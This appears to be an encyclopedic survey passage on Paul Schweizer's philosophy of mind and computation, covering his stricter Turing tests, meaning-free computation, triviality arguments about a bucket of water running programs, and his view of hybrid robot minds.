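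Another of his examples does not depend on externalism. Suppose that human thought runs on an inner symbolic language, as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn believed, and that engineers train an artificial neural network on human language until it passes the Total Turing Test. Suppose also that networks of that type could never have invented such a language. The network's success would then depend on humans having invented one. By contrast, intelligent Martians with their own language would already have passed the stricter test, whatever they were made of.

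Schweizer proposes starting a community of artificial agents in the same basic surroundings our ancestors had before language. That type of agent passes the test if the community develops a language and culture comparable to ours.

### Is the stricter test fair?

No single human could pass Schweizer's stricter test, because each of us learned a language that already existed. This is awkward for Schweizer given a principle in Harnad's *The Turing Test Is Not a Trick* (1992). Harnad argues that once we can no longer tell machines from people, we have no basis for denying of one what we affirm of the other. He wrote this before Schweizer's papers on the subject and has no known published reply to them, but the principle applies directly, because we credit strangers with understanding without asking what their ancestors invented.

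Schweizer can answer that we do not need to ask, because we already know that humans created language. That is a real difference in the evidence, but it concerns what a type can originate. A species might learn languages perfectly and yet be unable to invent one. If one of its members grew up among us, asked for water when thirsty and complained when we brought gin, it would be very odd to deny that it knew what "water" meant. Schweizer allows that a robot which had lived with us long enough might use our words meaningfully.

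The 2012 paper therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Schweizer draws. It gives good reason to think that a type of machine that can only borrow a culture lacks something humans have. But Schweizer also says that an artificial type must show that it can create its own culture before it counts as a genuine case of artificial mentality. This makes passing the test a requirement for having a mind, although he begins the paper by treating behavioural tests only as positive evidence, so failing one would not show that a machine lacks a mind.

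The test also needs a way to sort machines into types. A type might be as narrow as a single design or as broad as all neural networks or all digital computers. The broader the type, the easier it is for some community within it to pass. A robot that copied the human brain closely enough might count as the human type and pass without doing anything.

Schweizer says he is not concerned with how to run the test, but because human culture took tens of thousands of years to develop, he suggests simulating communities of artificial agents at much faster than real time. This would be difficult because the simulated world would have to be rich enough to give the agents something to talk about, without its designers building in the answers. A smaller test of language alone looks more feasible. Deaf children in Nicaragua, brought together in schools from the late 1970s, created a new sign language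 within a couple of decades. They did not start from nothing, since they had grown up around human gestures and customs, but the case suggests that a type's ability to create a language can become apparent within a generation or two.

Robert French (2000), in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, objects to any move towards harder tests, and mentions Schweizer's by name. He compares them to a test of strength that requires people to lift a rock weighing many tonnes. Anyone who passed would be strong, but nobody would pass, so the test would be useless. French thinks Turing's original test already has this problem, because if the questioning is rigorous enough, only something that has a human body and has lived a human life could pass.

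Language models have since passed a less rigorous version. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a model at the same time. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular persona, and 36 per cent when it was not. Much more capable models have appeared since. French had in mind a much harder test than five minutes with an ordinary interrogator, but the result makes it harder to believe that a human body and life are necessary to pass.

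Schweizer's papers on the test predate these models, so applying his stricter standard to them is an inference. Like his imaginary neural network, the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their conversational success is the kind he calls derivative. This doesn't show that they would fail his test, because his example simply assumed that the network could not invent a language. To check that assumption for real systems, researchers would have to start with agents that had never been exposed to human language.

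### A test for qualia

Even a type that passed the Truly Total Turing Test might have no experiences. Schweizer took up that possibility in a separate paper, "Could There Be a Turing Test for Qualia?", published in Müller and Ayesh (2012), *Revisiting Turing and His Test*, the proceedings of a symposium held in Birmingham that July. He uses Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning and action, and phenomenal consciousness, which is having qualia. He argues that if a robot passed the Total Turing Test, this would be evidence of access consciousness at most.

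He then proposes a version of that test in which interrogators question the robot at length about its experiences. If its answers held up as well as a person's, the behavioural evidence would be as good as what we have about each other. An unconscious machine might give the same answers, so this would not be proof. But anyone who still denied that the robot had qualia would have to point to a difference inside it, either in its physical make-up or in the computation it carries out. The type-physicalism that Schweizer defended in 1996 allows a denial based on physical make-up, while a functionalist could appeal only to a difference in computation.

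## From 1995: what it takes to compute, and what follows for AI

Schweizer's work on physical computation began with "Cracks in the Computational Foundations" (1995). By 2019 he denied that there is any fact about which computation a robot carries out. A functionalist who denies that a robot has experiences assumes that there is such a fact.

"Realization, Reduction and Psychological Autonomy" (2001) is about how mental states relate to the physical processes that realise them. In papers from 2008 and 2009 he argued that meaning plays no part in computation, and returned to the argument in 2017.

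### Computation without meaning

Schweizer's main opponent here is Jerry Fodor, who wrote that "there can be no computation without representation". A representation is something that stands for something else, as a word or a map does. In Fodor's theory, we think in an inner language. Believing that it is raining means having a sentence with that meaning stored in the right way. The sentence is also a physical state of the brain, so it can cause someone to pick up an umbrella.

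In *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, Schweizer finds a conflict in the computational theory of mind. Computation depends only on the form of symbols, so a procedure that works only when someone understands them is by definition not a computation. Whatever the inner sentences mean, their meaning therefore does nothing to produce the behaviour. He makes the same case in *Cognition without content*.

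Schweizer's *Cognitive Computation sans Representation* (2017) illustrates the point with a Turing machine that reads two symbols and writes a third. Its designer intended 1 to mean "true" and 0 to mean "false", so the machine computes "or". If we swap the meanings, the same machine computes "and".

| Machine reads | Machine writes | If 1 means true | If 0 means true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false or false: false | true and true: true |
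| 0, 1 | 1 | false or true: true | true and false: false |
| 1, 0 | 1 | true or false: true | false and true: false |
| 1, 1 | 1 | true or true: true | false and false: false |

Mark Sprevak uses cases like this to argue that we can't say which computation a machine performs without considering what its symbols mean. Schweizer answers that the computation is the symbol manipulation, which is the same under either interpretation, and that what the symbols stand for is a separate question. He adds that some machines only check whether strings of symbols follow a formal grammar, and that these strings need not mean anything.

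This gives him an unusual reply to the Chinese Room argument, which he reduces to two premises: minds have meaningful thoughts, and symbol manipulation cannot supply meaning. Schweizer rejects the first premise, while most defenders of the computational theory reject the second and try to show that the symbols do have meaning. He thinks this is a mistake, because even the axioms of arithmetic have unintended interpretations, and a program for speaking Chinese would hardly rule them out either. Searle supports the first premise by pointing out that he is conscious of what English words mean. But if consciousness depends only on what happens inside the skull, a brain in a vat could have the same experiences with quite different causes, so consciousness does not determine what a thought is about either.

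This is less radical than it sounds, since Schweizer accepts that brains may contain structures that mirror the outside world, such as spatial maps. He denies only that these structures need a further property of meaning to function. But meaning can help explain why a system succeeds. We could explain every turn a delivery robot makes without saying what its stored symbols stand for, but to explain why those turns take it to the right door, we have to mention that the symbols match the streets. Schweizer can accept this explanation, but then his dispute with Fodor is partly about whether such a match counts as representation.

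### The bucket of water

In "Triviality Arguments Reconsidered" (2019), Schweizer defends the computational theory of mind against the objection that everything computes. The objection relies on the idea behind Berkich's quartz smartphone, that a thing runs a program if we can match its physical states to the program's. Schweizer calls this the simple mapping account.

Such matches are easy to find. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. The molecules in a bucket of water are never arranged in exactly the same way twice, so at four successive moments the bucket is in four different states. If we count the first and third as A and the second and fourth as B, the bucket has run the program. In 1988 Putnam proved a general version of this for programs that take no input. Searle said that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, an early word processor.

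Schweizer sets out the objection in five premises:

1. This bucket of water does not have a mind.
2. Running the right program is fundamental to the human brain's status as a thinking thing.
3. The right program is some advanced version of Fodor's inner language. (This is only for the sake of argument.)
4. By the simple mapping account, the bucket runs that program too.
5. Anything that runs the right program has a mind.

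It follows that the bucket has a mind, which contradicts the first premise. Most defenders of the computational theory reject premise 4 by adding conditions to the simple mapping account, such as that the states must cause one another or must represent something. The bucket then no longer counts as running the program. Schweizer keeps premise 4 and rejects premise 5, the computational sufficiency thesis. He can still accept premise 2, because it says only that the program is fundamental to how brains think, and that can be true even if the bucket runs the same program.

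He rejects premise 5 partly because, he says, other sciences have nothing like it. Geologists have no tidy sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain. The claim about other sciences is overstated, because having 79 protons is enough to make an atom gold. He also argues that having a mind is a matter of degree, with no clear line between amoebas and apes. But a property that comes in degrees can still have a sufficient condition, as baldness does, since having no hair is enough to be bald.

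His better reason is that a theory of mind should explain what thinking things do, such as talk, plan and learn new tasks. The bucket does none of these, so there is no evidence of a mind to explain. Defenders of premise 5 can't give this obvious answer, because they hold that running the program is enough for a mind, whatever the bucket does. They have to argue that the bucket isn't really running the program.

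Many people found the computational theory exciting because it seemed to explain what a mind is, and this defence gives that up. Schweizer's version instead offers a mathematical description of how brains produce intelligent behaviour, and he compares its role to that of four-dimensional geometry in relativity. He therefore agrees with Searle that a program is not enough for a mind, but he thinks cognitive science does not need it to be enough.

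### From a drinks machine to a brain

If almost everything runs almost every program, scientists need a way to pick out the mappings that explain something. Schweizer illustrates his answer with a drinks machine, an example borrowed from Peter Godfrey-Smith. As Schiller describes it in *The Swapping Constraint*, a Coke costs 15 cents and the machine takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins.

| Money so far | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
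|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cents so far, no drink | 10 cents so far, no drink |
| 5 cents | 10 cents so far, no drink | Coke, back to none |
| 10 cents | Coke, back to none | Coke and 5 cents change, back to none |

As pure mathematics, this is just a pattern of three states, two inputs and three outputs, and the outputs could equally stand for flasks of vodka. To explain a drinks machine, we have to require that the inputs are real coins and the outputs real cans, and we have to match the three states to the parts of the mechanism that lead from coin to can. Schweizer calls a mapping that meets both requirements an explanatory/causal mapping.

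For a brain, the inputs and outputs would include the sentences of a conversation, and neuroscience would determine which physical states matter. We could test such a theory by checking whether the brain enters the neural state that matches the program's next state, and whether the person then says what the program predicts. Putnam had objected that once we fix the inputs and outputs, the program in between adds nothing, because we can map any program onto the events inside. Schweizer's second requirement meets this objection, since most of those programs would make false predictions about the brain.

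Schiller also describes a harder case from Godfrey-Smith, in which coins fall into a bucket of water and a device determines from the ripples whether to release a Coke. This setup takes real coins and could release real cans, so Schweizer has to rely on his second requirement. In the bucket, "5 cents so far" is just a list of ripple patterns with nothing else in common, and the device has to be built around that list. Schweizer could say that the device does the real work, as he says of an observer who decodes the radiation from Searle's wall into sentences.

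Schiller proposes a more precise test. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing how the system then behaves. The bucket fails this test, because after a swap someone would have to rebuild the device. Schiller intends the test to limit what counts as computing, but Schweizer could use it to decide which mappings explain something.

Schweizer's standard also rules out some respectable computational explanations in neuroscience. One group of brain cells turns signals about how fast the eyes are moving into signals about where they should point. Scientists describe this as integration, the operation in calculus that turns speed into position. Schweizer objects that they do not say which steps the brain follows, so it is unclear in what sense the brain computes anything. He would accept an analogue method, which uses continuous quantities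 instead of separate symbols, but only if someone specified it.

### The computational stance

Daniel Dennett held that we can treat a chess computer as wanting to win because doing so helps us predict its moves, without supposing that it contains a desire. Schweizer takes a similar "computational stance" towards programs. Treating a laptop as running a program lets us predict what it will do, whereas treating a stone that way is almost no use for prediction. He thinks there is no deeper fact about whether either really runs the program. He had already argued in "Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes" (2012) that a physical thing runs a program only to some degree.

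Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, argues against stricter accounts of computing, such as David Chalmers's view that the physical states must cause one another in a pattern that mirrors the program. His counterexample uses a Turing machine that adds one to a number written as a row of 1s. The machine moves right along the row, writes a 1 in the first empty square, moves back to the start and stops. Given two 1s, it produces three in seven steps. Schweizer worked through the steps with pencil and paper, drawing the tape after each one. No drawing caused the next, but he says the page still carries out the computation because every step is correct.

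Chalmers can reasonably reply that the computer here is the person with the pencil. Reading an empty square caused Schweizer to write a 1, and if the square had contained a 1, he would have moved on. That is the pattern of causes the program requires. The finished page looks more like a record of a computation, just as a printed list of moves is a record of a chess game.

Others say a system computes only if it would also have given the right answer to different inputs. Schweizer objects that no physical machine can handle every input. A six-digit calculator cannot add a million and a million, so he concludes that any line between real and false computers is arbitrary. But a vague distinction can still matter. The calculator is useful because, unlike the bucket, it would have given the right answer to any of a huge number of sums.

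His argument from error is more persuasive. Suppose a device adds correctly 50,000 times and then, because of a hidden fault, gives wrong answers for larger numbers. We can say that it adds badly or that it perfectly computes some other function. Both descriptions fit the physical facts, since a faulty device obeys the laws of nature as strictly as a sound one. We call it faulty because we wanted it to add. Schweizer therefore calls computational descriptions normative, meaning that they set a standard the device can fail to meet.

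He also recommends the simple mapping account because it adds nothing substantial to the mathematical theory of computation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, which has the same title as his chapter, points out that the mathematical theory does not cover how abstract computations relate to physical ones. The mathematics therefore supports a simple mapping no more than a strict one.

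### Do some things really compute?

Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2015 that a physical system computes only if computing is one of its functions, just as pumping blood is a function of the heart. A system that fails to perform its function has malfunctioned, so this account makes errors objective. Schweizer replies that evolution has no purposes. In his view, some traits cause animals to have more offspring, and what a trait is for is only our interpretation. Oron Shagrir argues at length in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that computing depends on representation, a view Schweizer had already rejected.

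The fullest reply to Schweizer is Coelho Mollo's *Against Computational Perspectivalism*. It defends Piccinini's approach, partly because biologists rely on functions to explain disease and other failures. It also argues that something about laptops must explain why treating them as computers is so useful, and that the obvious explanation is that they compute. This is a strong objection. Schweizer can reply that engineers built the laptop's parts to follow the program, but that is already an objective difference between a laptop and a stone. He accepts this difference but won't call it the difference between real and false computing, so the dispute about laptops is close to being a dispute over the word "computing".

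Whether computation depends on observers matters more for minds. Coelho Mollo objects that if computation exists only for observers, it cannot explain how observers come to exist. Schweizer can answer that he never said computing produces observers, since he rejects the sufficiency thesis. But in his 2017 paper he said a great strength of the computational theory is that it explains intelligence without an inner interpreter. If a brain computes only when someone interprets it that way, the theory still needs an interpreter, though one outside the head. To keep this strength, he has to explain intelligence by the brain's physical workings and treat the program as a summary of them.

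Curtis-Trudel cites Schweizer in *Computation in Context* (2024) and reaches a similar position. The same playing cards can be counted as one pack or as 52 cards. This does not make counting trivial, because once we know what to count, only one answer is right. Similarly, once we have chosen how to label a system's physical states, which program it runs is a question of fact. Engineers and scientists have good reasons for their choice of labels, such as building reliable circuits or respecting what is known about neurons. This adds to Schweizer's case by showing how computational claims can be false, and so informative, even if every object runs every program under some labelling.

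Piccinini has since changed his account. His 2024 book with Neal Anderson replaces the appeal to mechanisms with a stricter kind of mapping, though they still hold that only some physical systems compute. Kersten writes in a 2026 review, *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, that the difference between a laptop and a bucket of water is intuitive but surprisingly hard to justify. Schweizer has no known published reply to either work.

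### Artificial intelligence and hybrid minds

Schweizer rejects the sufficiency thesis as applied to machines, which Searle called strong AI. But his conclusion in "Triviality Arguments Reconsidered" is more favourable to AI than Searle's. He treats a mind as a collection of capacities. If a project in artificial general intelligence produced those capacities by computation, he writes, it should "potentially be deemed successful", even if humans have them for other reasons. He adds in a footnote that this may not extend to conscious experience.

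*Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds* (2017) presents a thought experiment in which scientists discover the program that human brains run and install it in a robot with an electronic brain. The robot passes a version of the Total Turing Test in which the judges know that it is a robot and assess only its intelligence. Schweizer argues that its experiences would probably still be very different from ours, because experience depends on what the brain is made of. The robot has no hormones, for example, so any moods it had would probably not feel like human ones. He calls its mind a hybrid because it combines human thinking with artificial experience.

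Schweizer argues that experiences are real events that take time. A program is an abstraction with no duration, and the same steps take far longer on gears than on a chip. Something abstract cannot produce a real event, he concludes, so the hardware must produce experiences. In support, he cites his 2002 note "Consciousness and Computation", which his reference list identifies as a reply to Dunlop.

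Functionalists do not have to accept this. They say that running a program produces experience, and running a program is a physical event that takes time. Two physical things can also share a pattern that has effects, as when a brass key and a steel key open the same lock because they have the same shape. Schweizer admits the question is open and invites functionalists to treat his conclusion as conditional.

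In a second thought experiment, engineers write the robot's program from scratch, so that neither its brain nor its way of thinking is human. The robot, Robbie, steps over a log and explains in English that he did not want to trip. Schweizer uses the externalist argument from his work on the Turing test to argue that Robbie's mind is still partly human, because his beliefs and desires depend on a human language. A purely artificial mind would again require robots that had developed their own language.

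This fits awkwardly with his other work from the same period. He treats the content of beliefs here as a core feature of minds, but in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation* as at most a convenient gloss added by human theorists. He can hold both views if Robbie has beliefs only in the sense that we find it useful to describe him as having them. But then the human part of Robbie's mind is part of our description of him, and it is less clear that engineers face any obstacle to building a purely artificial mind.

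### AI ethics and risk

PhilPeople and dblp list nothing by Schweizer on AI ethics, the moral status of machines, AI risk, alignment, governance or language models, and his Centre for South Asian Studies profile does not include these subjects among his research interests. His chapter on a "normative" account of computation appeared in a volume with "Ethical" in its title, but it is about physical computation. The account concerns whether a device follows the rules we set for it, and he says it has nothing to do with ethics.

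The paper on hybrid minds comes closest to the question of moral status, since it describes a robot with experiences of its own. It does not discuss how anyone should treat such a robot.

These sources do not show what Schweizer thinks about the ethics or risks of AI. PhilPeople's list ends in 2020, before chatbots based on language models came into wide use, and publication lists do not normally include interviews or open letters.
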